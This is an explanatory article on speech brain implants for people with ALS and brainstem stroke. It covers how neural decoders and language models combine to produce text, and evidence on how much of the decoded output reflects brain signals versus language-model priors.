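# Speech brain implants and language models: does the decoded text say what the user meant?

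## What does a speech implant do, and for whom?

A speech implant is a brain-computer interface for people who can no longer speak intelligibly. Electrodes are placed on or in the speech motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. They record activity while the user tries to talk, and software turns the recording into text or a synthetic voice. So far the users have been people who have had a brainstem stroke and people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) or a related illness. ALS is a progressive disease of the nerve cells that control muscle. Most of the systems also contain a language model, which uses patterns in text to estimate how likely a sequence of words is. In these systems, the sentence on the screen is the software's best guess based on the brain recording and those estimates.

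A decoded sentence can be wrong and still read well. A man with ALS, known as T15, was using his implant at home when it produced "thank you and i will have this later". He marked the sentence "one word wrong". *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a short list of examples from his daily life, with his rating but not the sentence he intended. He may have meant "read this later", "do this later" or "have lunch later". A listener had no reason to suspect any of the words. He rated another sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as "mostly correct", and a listener might have asked about that one because it is so odd.

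When an implant produces a fluent sentence, is it the one the user meant, and how could anyone tell? The same question arose with facilitated communication, a discredited method in which helpers supported a disabled person's hand at a keyboard and unknowingly wrote the messages themselves. Whether the comparison is fair depends on what the implants record and from whom.

### How ALS and brainstem stroke take speech away

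Speaking takes split-second coordination of more than 100 muscles. *The speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2024 review by Silva, Littlejohn and colleagues from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes how commands travel from the motor cortex down a bundle of nerve fibres to the brainstem, and then along the cranial nerves to the muscles of the mouth and throat. A brainstem stroke cuts this route partway down. ALS destroys the motor neurons along it, usually over months or years. In both cases, a person can know exactly what to say and try to say it, but the muscles respond badly or not at all.

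Dysarthria is a partial loss of speech. The muscles still move, but weakly or with poor coordination, and others find the speech hard or impossible to follow. Anarthria is the complete inability to articulate intelligible speech, though some people with it can still make sounds. The first person to use a speech implant for whole words had a brainstem stroke at 20 and could still grunt and moan at 36, when the study began. He typed about five correct words a minute by moving his head.

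Locked-in syndrome is a wider paralysis in which a person is awake and aware but can move almost nothing except, typically, the eyes. In complete locked-in syndrome, the person also loses eye movement, the last voluntary signal. Eye movement matters for trust in decoded text because someone who can still look at a button can reject a wrong sentence. None of the people in the best-known implant studies was completely locked in. T15, for example, could still move his eyes and had some movement in his neck.

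These conditions often spare language, the knowledge of words, grammar and meaning that speech expresses. The stroke survivor just described scored 26 out of 30 on a standard screening test of mental function, and his paralysis made a full score physically impossible. T15 got the highest score available to him on a modified version. In aphasia, by contrast, damage to the cortex affects the ability to produce or understand language itself, and Silva and colleagues consider it unclear whether the same approach could work there. The trials have therefore concentrated on people whose ability to compose a sentence was in little doubt, and the open question is whether the implant decoded a particular sentence correctly.

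### Why the motor cortex still signals speech

If the damage is downstream of the cortex, the cortex may keep producing speech commands that never reach the muscles. This was not certain, because ALS also attacks motor neurons in the cortex itself, and a brain region might plausibly stop producing speech commands after years in which they had no effect.

In *Neuroprosthesis for Decoding Speech in a Paralyzed Person with Anarthria*, Moses, Metzger and colleagues (2021) tested this with the stroke survivor, about 16 years after he lost his speech. They asked him to try to say single words from a list of 50 while they recorded from his cortex. Without a language model, their software picked the right word 47.1% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

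*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) reports a finer test with T12, a woman with ALS. The researchers measured how similar her neural patterns for different consonants were, and compared this with how similar the mouth movements for those consonants are in a person who speaks normally. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.61, far above chance. Years into T12's paralysis, sounds that use the mouth in similar ways still had similar patterns in her cortex.

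That result also shows that the electrodes pick up instructions for movement. Willett and colleagues had placed two more groups of electrodes in part of Broca's area, a region that textbooks long linked to producing speech, and found little or no usable information there. The implants depend on attempted speech, which means trying to move the mouth whether or not sound comes out, and not on inner speech, the words a person says silently in the mind. The typical mistake at this stage is therefore to confuse sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, regardless of what the words mean.

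### Electrodes in the cortex and on its surface

Two kinds of electrode have produced the main results, and the first goes into the brain tissue. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the four square arrays that T15 received, each 3.2 millimetres across with 64 electrodes. A pneumatic tool drives the electrodes 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, where each picks up the firing of one or a few neurons.

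The second kind, used in a technique called electrocorticography, lies on the brain's surface without piercing it. The grid that Moses and colleagues used measured 6.7 by 3.5 centimetres and held 128 flat discs, 4 millimetres apart. Each disc records the combined activity of the many neurons beneath it, so the signal is less detailed, but one grid covers far more of the speech area.

The usual argument for surface grids is stability. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*, a person with ALS used six spoken commands to run computer applications for three months, with a median accuracy of about 91%, and the researchers never had to retrain the system. Arrays inside the cortex injure some tissue, and their signals drift. T12 had to attempt 260 to 480 practice sentences at the start of each test day. Silva and colleagues call the surface grid a strong candidate for clinical use,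 though they build such systems themselves, and newer evidence has weakened the case against arrays. In T15, more than 90% of the electrodes on each array could still detect firing neurons over 19 months after surgery, and software that continually adjusted itself corrected for most of the drift. T15 is only one person, but the best accuracy figures also come from this participant.

More electrodes help. When Willett and colleagues reanalysed T12's recordings with different numbers of electrodes, each doubling cut the errors by nearly half.

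### How researchers count errors

A phoneme is a basic speech sound, such as the "p" that distinguishes "pat" from "bat". The systems described here use 39 phonemes for American English. A trained network called the neural decoder turns the brain recording into probabilities, usually of phonemes, and a language model then helps turn the uncertain sounds into a sentence. Choosing among 39 phonemes is a far smaller problem than choosing among 125,000 words, and the switch from whole words to phonemes is a large part of why vocabularies grew so quickly after 2021.

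The standard score is the word error rate, which is the number of words substituted, inserted or deleted, divided by the number of words in the correct sentence. Suppose a user means "I do not want the blue blanket tonight", which is eight words, and the screen shows "I do want the new blanket tonight". One word is missing and another is wrong, so the rate is two in eight, or 25%. Both mistakes count equally, although "new" for "blue" is a nuisance and the missing "not" turns a refusal into a request. A low rate is good, but it doesn't show which words were wrong.

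Silva and colleagues report that developers of ordinary speech recognition treat a 5% word error rate as the standard for professional transcription and anything up to 25% as acceptable. If errors were independent, a system with a 25% rate would get an eight-word sentence entirely right only about one time in ten. In practice errors cluster, so more sentences are entirely right. Moses and colleagues had a median rate of about 25%, but their system decoded 80 of 150 test sentences perfectly.

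Researchers can calculate an error rate only if they know what sentence the user intended. They usually arrange this with a copy task, in which the user tries to say a sentence shown on a screen. In free use, the user chooses the words, so there is no outside record of the intended sentence. Nearly all the headline figures come from copy tasks, although the sentences that matter to a family, or to a doctor asking about consent, come from free use.

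### From 50 words to 125,000

Before 2021, researchers had decoded only vowel sounds and phonemes from a paralysed person, using a two-channel electrode. The table gives the four results that established the field, all from copy tasks.

| Year | Study | User | Electrodes | Vocabulary | Word error rate | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Moses and colleagues | Man, brainstem stroke | 128, on the surface | 50 | 25.6% (median) | 15.2 (median) |
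| 2023 | Willett and colleagues | Woman (T12), ALS | 128 in the speech area, inside the cortex | 125,000 | 23.8% | 62 |
| 2023 | Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues | Woman, stroke | 253, on the surface | 1,024 | 25.5% (median) | 78 (median) |
| 2024 | Card and colleagues | Man (T15), ALS | 256, inside the cortex | 125,000 | 2.5% | 31.6 |

In the 2021 study, the man attempted one word at a time, pausing after each, and every test sentence used only the 50 words on the list. Two systems published in *Nature* on the same day in 2023 let their users attempt whole sentences without those pauses. Willett and colleagues expanded the vocabulary to cover most of the English language. In *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (2023), Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues worked with a woman who silently mouthed her sentences. Their system produced text, a voice resembling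 her own from before her stroke, and the facial movements of an avatar.

The error rate stayed near 25% between 2021 and 2023, but the vocabulary grew from 50 words to 125,000, which made the task much harder. When Willett and colleagues gave T12 the 50-word test from the 2021 study, her error rate was 9.1%. This is only a loose comparison with the 2021 result, because one participant had ALS and the other had had a stroke, and the electrodes were different. Willett and colleagues thought the large-vocabulary error rate of 24% was probably still too high for everyday use, and Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024) likewise described error rates of around 25% as a limit on the usefulness of both 2023 systems.

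The 2024 result removed most of that objection, at least for one man. After 30 minutes of practice sentences on the first day, T15's system made almost no errors with the 50-word list. The researchers left his first attempt out of the figures because he cried with joy when the right words came up, and they stopped the test so that he and his family could celebrate. On the second day, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and another 1.4 hours of practice data, the error rate was 9.8%. It later settled at about 2.5%, which is the source of the often-quoted 97.5% accuracy. T15 had twice as many electrodes in the speech area as T12, and the software had improved, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the electrodes, the software or T15 himself.

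His pace was about half of T12's, and natural conversation runs at around 150 words a minute or more. The fairer comparison is with his earlier methods, which gave him 6.3 correct words a minute with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people practised at interpreting his speech.

### Where things stand in late 2026

Very few people have a speech implant. Published accounts describe at least seven: the two stroke survivors in San Francisco, T12, T15, the user of the six commands, and two women whose cases became public this autumn. The real total is somewhat higher, but most of what is known about these devices still comes from studies with one participant each.

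Two academic programmes dominate the field. One is BrainGate, which uses arrays inside the cortex and ran the studies with T12 and T15. BrainGate's *Our Publications* lists Stanford, Brown, Massachusetts General Hospital and the University of California, Davis, among its partners. T15 has now used his system at home for nearly two years. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), the Davis researchers have since reported turning brain signals directly into audible speech for a 46-year-old man with ALS, and helping a 58-year-old woman, a trained singer who lost her voice to the disease, to sing a scale.

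The other programme is UCSF's BRAVO trial, which uses surface grids and produced the 2021 result and the avatar. Researchers have also been working to reduce the delay before speech is heard. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, describes a surface-grid system that has a 1,024-word vocabulary and starts producing sound about 1.1 seconds after it detects an attempt to speak.

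T15's system and the 2021 grid both have a connector that passes through the scalp, with a cable to outside computers. For T15, this means that trained care partners spend about 20 minutes on setup each day, and that the computers sit on a wheeled rack that cannot leave the house. Fully implanted devices, which have nothing crossing the skin, already existed for simpler tasks. People had used them at home to select letters with a decoded "click", which is much slower than speech.

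In June 2026 a Michigan woman in her 60s with a motor neuron disease became the first participant to receive the Connexus, a fully implanted speech device from the Texas firm Paradromics. It records from inside the cortex and transmits wirelessly through the skin. Paradromics (2026) reported that by September she was choosing her own words and had talked to her grandchildren on the phone. The trial has three sites, at Davis, Michigan and Mass General Brigham in Boston, and its lead investigator, David Brandman, co-wrote both T15 papers. So far, the company's evidence for accuracy is two quoted replies that matched what she intended, which is a demonstration rather than a measurement of how often the decoded text is right. She retains some speech, and her husband can often understand her, so at least one listener has an independent way to check the decoded text.

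Other companies make hardware that could in principle do the same work. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026), in *From Neurons to Conversation*, list Neuralink's N1, which uses flexible threads, Synchron's Stentrode, which sits inside a blood vessel, and Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7, a thin sheet that conforms to the brain's surface. Placing the implant in a blood vessel avoids open brain surgery but gives a weaker and less precise signal, which makes it harder to tell one consonant from another.

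## How do brain signals and a language model become a sentence?

T15's home system is the best-documented speech implant. Like most systems that produce text, it first decodes phonemes from brain signals, then turns them into a sentence. The decoding uses no microphone, so the brain recording is the only evidence of what the user tried to say.

### From voltages to phoneme probabilities

The system Card and colleagues describe samples the voltage at each of 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. The software filters out slow fluctuations, subtracts noise common to all the electrodes on an array, and calculates two figures per electrode. The first is a count of spikes, the sharp voltage dips that occur when a nearby neuron fires, and it includes only dips that go beyond 4.5 times the electrode's usual variation. The second is spike-band power, the strength of the signal between 250 and 5,000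 cycles a second, which also reflects neurons whose signals are too faint to cross that threshold. The software sums or averages these figures over 20-millisecond bins, so the neural decoder receives 512 numbers 50 times a second.

Every 80 milliseconds, the decoder turns the recent numbers into probabilities for 41 options: the 39 phonemes, silence, and a "blank" that means no new sound. During the "n" in "now", for example, it might give 60% to "n", 25% to "d" (which the tongue makes in nearly the same place), and a little to each of the other options.

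The decoder keeps up with drift in the signals by learning a correction for each day and by training in the background while T15 uses it. It trains on copy-task sentences and on sentences from daily life that T15 has confirmed as correct. If he confirms a wrong sentence, it becomes a training example with the wrong sounds.

### Training without timings: the CTC loss

Researchers train the decoder on brain recordings, each paired with the sentence the user attempted. They don't know when each sound began, because the user's speech is not clear enough for them to label the timing. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* gives this as the reason for using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that needs only the order of the sounds.

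Under CTC, the decoder's output is a series of 80-millisecond frames, and a "path" gives each frame one label, either a phoneme or a blank. To read a path, the software merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks. Take the word "now", which has two phonemes, "n" and "ow", and suppose it lasts four frames. The paths "n, n, ow, ow" and "blank, n, ow, blank" both reduce to "n, ow", and so do 13 others. CTC multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results. In the notation of *Improvement of Acoustic Models Fused with Lip Visual Information for Low-Resource Speech*, slightly simplified:

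P(sounds | data) = Σ over matching paths of Π over frames of P(label in that frame | data)

Training adjusts the network to raise this total for the correct sentence, however the sounds line up in time. The blank also allows a sound to repeat. "Unnamed" has two "n" sounds in a row, which would merge into one without a blank between them. Networks trained this way tend to be overconfident, which matters when a system has to assess its own errors.

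### From phonemes to words

Much of what is known about the later steps comes from two public competitions, the Brain-to-Text benchmarks. Researchers released recordings from T12 and T15 with a baseline version of the software, and other teams try to decode sentences whose correct text is withheld.

The baseline uses a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, report that this model was built from 634 million sentences, or 99 billion words, from OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. The initial word probabilities used to decode what a man with ALS says to his family are therefore based on how people write on the internet.

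A vocabulary of 125,000 words allows roughly 10^51 ten-word sentences, far too many to score one by one. Beam search instead keeps a limited set of high-scoring partial sentences. At each frame, it extends them with every sound that could continue a dictionary word, updates their scores, and drops those that score too far below the best. The baseline keeps up to 7,000 partial sentences at a time.

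The search follows a pronunciation dictionary, so it can only produce real words, even when it gets a sentence wrong. One of T15's sentences came out as "i want to get access to the premium waters for the anna doll", which he marked incorrect.

"Aunt" and "ant" have the same phonemes in many American accents, so the phoneme probabilities cannot distinguish them and the language model alone must choose. *LightBeam* (Feghhi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "They're happy". If the search commits to the most common spelling as soon as it has the sound, it will choose "there" and cannot produce the right sentence. The paper's decoder keeps up to three spellings for each sequence of sounds until later words determine which to use.

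### Words that change after the user stops speaking

While T15 is talking, words appear on the screen one at a time, and signal processing delays them by about a fifth of a second. When he stops, the system readjusts the neural measurements, reruns the phoneme decoder over the whole utterance, repeats the beam search with a fuller n-gram model, and passes the candidate sentences to a large language model for rescoring. Any word can change at this point, including one that was already correct.

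With the current decoder, this takes a median of 1.8 seconds, about 1.6 of which are spent on language modelling. For sentences of 20 words or more, the median is 5.2 seconds. The benchmark version uses OPT, a large language model with 6.7 billion parameters, to score up to 100 candidate sentences. OPT uses the whole sentence, while the n-gram model uses only the previous four words, so words at the end of a sentence can change which words are chosen at the beginning.

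Most of these late changes are presumably improvements, since *Brain-to-Text Decoding with Context-Aware Neural Representations and Large Language Models* (2024) reports significantly more errors without the rescoring step. But T15 still has to check the final sentence, because words may have changed after they first appeared.

Punctuation is also added late. LightBeam tries a full stop, a question mark and an exclamation mark on each candidate sentence and keeps the version its language model scores as most likely. A speaker would use pitch to turn "you fed the dog" into a question, but LightBeam's choice of punctuation is a guess based on the words.

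### The score that picks the winner

The rule for combining the two kinds of evidence is older than the current implants. *Brain-to-text*, a 2015 study, took it from speech recognition, where it is an application of Bayes' rule: the probability of a sentence given the neural data is proportional to the probability of the data given the sentence, multiplied by the prior probability of the sentence. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and developers then add two adjustable numbers:

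score = log P(neural data | words) + α log P(words) + β × (number of words)

The first term is high when the recording looks like an attempt to say those words. The second is the prior. The third is a word-insertion bonus. Every extra word multiplies the prior by another number below one, so without the bonus the score would favour sentences with words missing. The exact form of the bonus varies. *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis*, which describes a system for spelling out sentences letter by letter, uses the logarithm of the word count instead.

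The number α sets how much the prior counts. When α is 0, the prior has no influence on the choice between two sentences, and when α is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule with a length correction. As α rises, the output becomes more like the language model's training text. Up to a point this removes errors, because most of what people say is fairly ordinary. Beyond that point, the system starts replacing unusual sentences that it had decoded correctly from the brain signals.

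An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A user attempts "I am now in pain". The neural evidence favours "now" over "not" by 5 to 1. The language model has seen "I am not in pain" far more often, and its prior favours "not" by 20 to 1. Both sentences have five words, so the insertion bonus makes no difference. The prior's odds are raised to the power α and set against the neural odds:

| α | Prior odds for "not" | Winner | Confidence |
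|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | "now", 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 0.5 | about 4.5 to 1 | "now", about 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 1 | 20 to 1 | "not", 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 400 to 1 | "not", 80 to 1 | 99% |

At α = 1, the system assigns 80% probability to the opposite of what the user meant. At α = 0.5, "now" is slightly more probable. The more probable word changes at about α = 0.54.

If both sets of odds were accurate for this user, choosing "not" at α = 1 would be right on four out of five such occasions and wrong on the fifth, when the user really is in pain. The more serious problem is that the prior may not be accurate for this user. A prior built from web pages doesn't reflect the fact that a nurse has just asked where it hurts. If the odds in this user's own conversations were 3 to 1 for "not", "now" would win even at α = 1. Lowering α for everyone would cause the reverse mistake, because some people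 who attempted "not" would get "now" from a noisy signal. Better neural evidence helps in both cases. If it favored "now" by 100 to 1, "now" would win at α = 1 even with the prior in the example.

### What α is in practice

Feghhi and colleagues list baseline weights for T15's recordings of 0.325 for the neural score, 0.45 for the 5-gram model and 0.55 for the large language model. Together, the two language models have about three times the weight of the neural score, so α is roughly 3. For T12 all three weights are 0.5, so α is 2. Papers use α for different weights, sometimes for the neural one, so their values are not directly comparable. *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) expresses the same trade-off with weights of λ and 1 − λ, and an α of 3 corresponds to a λ of 0.75.

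The weight works more as a conversion between two scores on different scales than as a measure of how much the brain and the language model each contributed, so a three-to-one weighting doesn't mean that three quarters of the sentence came from the language model. T15's original decoder processed the last 280 milliseconds of activity every 80 milliseconds, so successive frames share much of their data. Adding up their scores counts some of the same evidence several times, and a low weight partly corrects for this. The neural term is also a substitute for the probability of the data given the sounds, because a CTC network gives the probability of the sounds given the data. T15, whose decoder is the more accurate of the two, also has the higher α.

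The setting depends on which sentences the developers used to tune it. Nearly 7,700 of the roughly 11,000 sentences in T15's benchmark come from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations, and only 79 are random strings of words. Settings tuned on this mixture suit sentences about as predictable as telephone conversation.

The text used to train the language model matters as much as the weight the decoder gives the model. *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface* trained a 3-gram model on the same sentences it used in the test. The training data therefore contained every correct answer, which improves the decoder's results on those sentences but gives little evidence of how well it would decode sentences outside that list.

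### Which messages suffer most

A message needs stronger neural evidence to be chosen if the language model gives it a low probability. For example, if a name is missing from the dictionary, the search cannot produce it however clear the signal is. Card and colleagues gave T15 a way to spell such words letter by letter. The language model also gives rare words a low probability, and the neural evidence for them is often weaker too, because T15's decoder was more accurate on words that had appeared more often in its training data.

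The concern about the other kinds of message is based on how the score works, not on measurements of each kind. Negations are short and easily lost. "Can" and "can't" differ by about one consonant, each fits almost anywhere the other does, and the wrong one reverses the meaning. A joke, a change of mind, a confession, or a complaint from someone who never complains often depends on one word that nobody would predict.

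A user's accent may do little harm, because the decoder learns from the user's own brain activity and can link an unusual pronunciation to the standard phoneme label, provided the user is consistent. Feghhi and colleagues found no significant gain from allowing several pronunciations per word, though they tested only two participants, T12 and T15. The language model is more likely to alter dialect grammar. If a user says "he don't" and the model's training text nearly always has "he doesn't", the model will keep biasing the output towards the standard form.

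Adapting the language model to the user reduces the problem. When Feghhi and colleagues left out a step that trained their language model on sentences from the benchmarks, the error rate rose from 14.2% to 15.9% on T12's validation sentences and from 6.4% to 7.3% on T15's. But a model trained on a person's habits would presumably also make it harder for that person to say something out of character.

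### How much freedom the language model has

Designs differ in what the language model is allowed to write and in whether it has the brain recording to go on.

| Design | What the language model can write | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram search with rescoring | One of the candidates from the search | Candidate sentences; the neural score is added separately |
| Rewriting a draft | Any sentence | Drafts, sometimes with phonemes, but no recording |
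| End-to-end decoding | Any sentence | Features of the recording itself |
| Direct voice synthesis | Nothing, as there is no text stage | Not applicable |

Rescoring gives the large language model the least freedom of the designs that produce text. It can promote a candidate from 40th place to first, but it cannot add a word that none of the candidates contains. The same limit applies to one entry in *Brain-to-Text Benchmark '24* (2024), which ran two decoders and had a chat model choose between their finished sentences. The decoders had error rates of 8.9% and 9.2% on their own, and choosing between their sentences lowered the error rate to 8.3%.

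LightBeam loosens the limit slightly by applying a large language model about once a second during the search, so the model influences which candidates survive. This cuts the memory needed from about 320 gigabytes to 10, which makes it more realistic to run the decoder on a home computer. Feghhi and colleagues warn that the text may "jitter" when the large model ranks the candidates differently from the n-gram model that scored the words first.

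A rewriting model has much more freedom. In one version, developers train several copies of the decoder from different random starting points, then give all their drafts to a large language model, which writes the final sentence. Zhang and colleagues used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to merge ten drafts of each of T12's sentences, and the error rate fell from 6.4% to 5.1%. This works because the model also receives each decoder's phonemes, so it can learn which sounds a particular decoder tends to confuse and correct for them. Disagreement among the drafts also shows roughly where the evidence was weak. But the model never receives the recording, and developers have no α to turn down. If it writes a word that appears in no draft, nothing in the procedure checks that word against the brain signals.

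End-to-end decoders remove the separate stages. Zhang and colleagues' BIT (BraIn-to-Text) starts with a neural encoder trained on 367 hours of recordings from people and monkeys, mostly from monkeys making arm movements. The encoder learns to fill in masked stretches of brain activity, and then to identify phonemes using CTC. Another layer converts the encoder's output into the numerical format that a language model uses for words. A small language model, trained on audio as well as text, receives this followed by the instruction "decode the above neural activity into an English sentence" and writes the sentence one word or part of a word at a time.

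Such a model has no fixed dictionary, so in principle it could write a name that the n-gram search could never produce. But its prior is spread through the model's parameters, mixed with everything else the model has learned, rather than being a separate term in a formula. BIT also picks each piece of text partly at random from the most likely options, a method that Zhang and colleagues chose for speed, so the same recording could yield different sentences on two runs. A single BIT model had an error rate of 15.7% on T12's hidden sentences, compared with 6.4% when the same kind of encoder fed an n-gram search with rescoring.

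The review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (September 2026) still gave the advantage to the staged design on T12's benchmark. Two months later, *MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, nearly closed the gap. It uses two language models to write drafts from different views of the same recording, and a third to produce the final sentence from the drafts and the recording. Its error rate was 6.9% for T12 and 3.6% on the public part of T15's test, where BIT's staged version had scored 4.1%. The third model always picks the most likely option, which removes the randomness. Like BIT, *MAS-BIT* needs the complete utterance before it can start, so it does not yet work live.

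MAS-BIT also tests whether a model that may write anything still uses the brain recording. On T15's validation sentences, there were 49 cases in which both drafts were wrong and the final sentence was exactly right, and 36 of these contained a correct word found in neither draft. When the researchers kept the drafts but swapped in the recording from a different sentence, every such recovery that they could test disappeared, and the output as a whole became useless. This shows that the new words depended on the recording and were not just guesses. However, the final model also lost 68 of the 451 words that only one of the two drafts had right.

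Khajehnejad and colleagues describe a related choice about what the decoder should predict. Low-level targets, such as movements and sounds, are vulnerable to noise and drift, while with higher-level targets, such as meanings, language priors may outweigh the neural evidence. Every design described so far uses phonemes somewhere in its training, which ties it to the sounds the user attempted.

Direct voice synthesis turns brain signals into speech without first producing text. T15's home system also speaks, but it reads out the decoded sentence, including any mistakes. Chandra, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Brain2Speech-Net*, instead convert T12's recordings into the internal sound code of a speech synthesiser, which turns the code into audio. They do this partly because language models with strong priors "may also override neural evidence". No component compares possible sentences, and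 no dictionary restricts the output, although what the synthesiser has learned about how English sounds still influences it. So far, this method is much less accurate. Listeners also still use context to guess what they cannot make out, but they can hear when a word is blurred and ask the user to repeat it.

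## How much of the text comes from the brain and how much from the model?

Model-supplied content means words that appear in the decoded text because the language model rated them likely, not because the neural evidence supported them. Nobody can identify these words just by reading the text, but researchers can estimate how many there are by removing one source of information. Some have switched off the language model. Others have kept it and fed it noise, or built systems that turn brain signals into sound without producing text.

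### Decoding without the language model

Moses and colleagues made the most direct comparison, with the stroke survivor who had a 50-word vocabulary. He attempted 150 sentences in blocks of ten. When the software decoded his cortical signals without a language model, the median word error rate was 60.5%. Adding a language model trained on sentences that people recruited online had written with the same 50 words reduced the rate to 25.6%. When the language model generated sentences at random, with no brain data, the error rate measured against the sentences he had attempted was 92.1%.

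The share of the text credited to the brain signals or the language model depends on which one you add first. A blank screen has an error rate of 100%. If you start with the brain signals, they remove about 40 points of error and the language model removes another 35. If you start with the language model, it removes only 8 points and the brain signals remove about 66. The language model is good at choosing between a few plausible words but nearly useless at guessing a sentence from scratch, so most of its value depends on having a brain signal to work with. Neither order is the right one, so a claim that some text is "60% brain and 40% model" has no fixed meaning. It makes more sense to ask whether a particular word would have changed if the brain signal had been different.

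The language model lowered the average number of mistakes for almost all of the test sentences. The 35-point improvement is an average, so some sentences may have gotten worse.

Later systems decode phonemes, so switching off the language model leaves a string of sounds and no words to score. Researchers use the phoneme error rate instead, which works like the word error rate but counts sounds. Willett and colleagues reported both for T12:

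| Test with T12 | Phoneme errors before the language model | Word errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 words, live | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Same recordings, better language model | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| Better language model, training data recorded closer in time to the test | 17.0% | 11.8% |
| 50 words, live | 21.4% | 9.1% |

Only the language model changed between the first two rows, and word errors fell by about a quarter. In the 50-word test, T12's phonemes were decoded slightly less accurately than in the large-vocabulary test, yet the word error rate was less than half as high. A small vocabulary is also a strong prior, because a rough outline of the sounds is enough to pick one word out of 50. When the researchers reprocessed the same recordings with larger and larger vocabularies, most of the advantage remained only up to about 100 words, and increasing the vocabulary beyond about 1,000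 words made little further difference.

Willett and colleagues concluded that good decoding is "not overly reliant on a language model". That seems partly right. With one phoneme in five wrong, only about half of three-phoneme words would come through intact if errors were independent. The full system got roughly three quarters of the words right, so the language model was correcting many of them, but it could do so only because four phonemes in five were already right.

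T12's signals were also strong enough to identify words without a language model. In a separate test, she attempted single words from a set of 50, and a simple classifier identified the right one 94% of the time from one second of neural activity. It identified single phonemes only 62% of the time, presumably because a whole word involves more movement and so gives more evidence. The equivalent word accuracy for the man in the 2021 study was 47.1%, so how much of the text comes from the brain can vary a great deal between users and sets of electrodes.

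Falling word error rates are therefore weak evidence that a system decodes brain activity better. Card and colleagues credit an improved language model with part of T15's advantage over T12, and think T15's slower speech may also have helped. Chandra and colleagues attribute much of the progress on the public Brain-to-Text benchmark to language modelling rather than to better extraction of the neural signal.

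### Decoding without the brain

The opposite test keeps the language model but replaces the brain recording with input that carries no information about the sentence. If the output scores as well as before, the system was not using the brain recording. MAS-BIT passed a test of this kind, because its output became useless when it was given the recording from a different sentence.

Several systems that claimed to turn electroencephalography (EEG) into text got much of that text from the language model instead of the brain. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and the skull blurs and weakens the signal. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely copied design in which an encoder passes EEG features to a pretrained language model, which writes a sentence. The recordings came from volunteers reading film reviews and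 Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained one copy of each model on the EEG and another on random numbers, then tested both copies on both kinds of input.

The table gives their results for BART, the language model in the original design. The score, BLEU-1, is roughly the percentage of words in the output that also appear in the correct sentence.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score, writing unaided | Score with teacher forcing |
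|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 |

Real brain data made no useful difference at either stage. A model that had never received EEG did slightly better than one trained on hours of it. One of the other language models, T5, scored highest with real EEG throughout, but only about a point higher than with noise throughout (16.6 against 15.5), which is at best weak evidence of a signal.

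Teacher forcing accounts for the jump from 14 to 39. Before the model predicts each word, the software gives it the correct preceding words, even if the model had predicted different ones. After "thank you very", a model can guess "much" without a brain recording. Teacher forcing is standard in training language models, but in a test it reveals much of the answer. A person using a communication device has no correct sentence to feed in, so a score obtained this way is irrelevant to real use.

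When the models had to write unaided, their output was fluent but unrelated to the text the volunteers had read. One volunteer had read a lukewarm comment on a film. The model trained on EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the model trained on noise produced a sentence about someone with a political science degree from the University of Virginia. About two thirds of the training sentences came from Wikipedia, and both models had learned to write the kind of sentence that opens its biographies.

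Fluency therefore doesn't show whether a sentence came from the user's brain or from the language model. The model supplies the grammar, plausible detail and confident tone whether or not there is any brain signal. A better model would make output produced without a signal more convincing. The sentence about the House of Representatives even includes a date, which people tend to take as a sign that a speaker knows the facts.

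The dispute continues. According to *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026), several prominent EEG systems still depend on teacher forcing in their tests, because their output is too poor to assess without it. DeWave's developers openly said that they supplied the correct earlier words so that one mistake would not lead to others. This turns the task into identifying one word at a time, which is legitimate to study because EEG might contain some information about a word even if it cannot support a sentence. But a system still needs to do better on that task with EEG than with noise as input, and some have not.

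### Recordings from outside the skull

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the brain's magnetic fields with sensors around the head. Like EEG, it doesn't require surgery. It generally gives a clearer signal than EEG, but conventional scanners are large and need a shielded room.

Early MEG results had some of the same problems. *NeuSpeech* (2024) used recordings from Dutch speakers, and its samples include a few sentences that match the original word for word and a few that are gibberish. In another sample, the correct sentence was about a reporter interviewing a tired ballerina, but the model wrote that the pupils walked to school playing merrily on their purple drums. A reader who saw only the model's output could reject the gibberish but would have no way to tell that the sentence about the drums was wrong.

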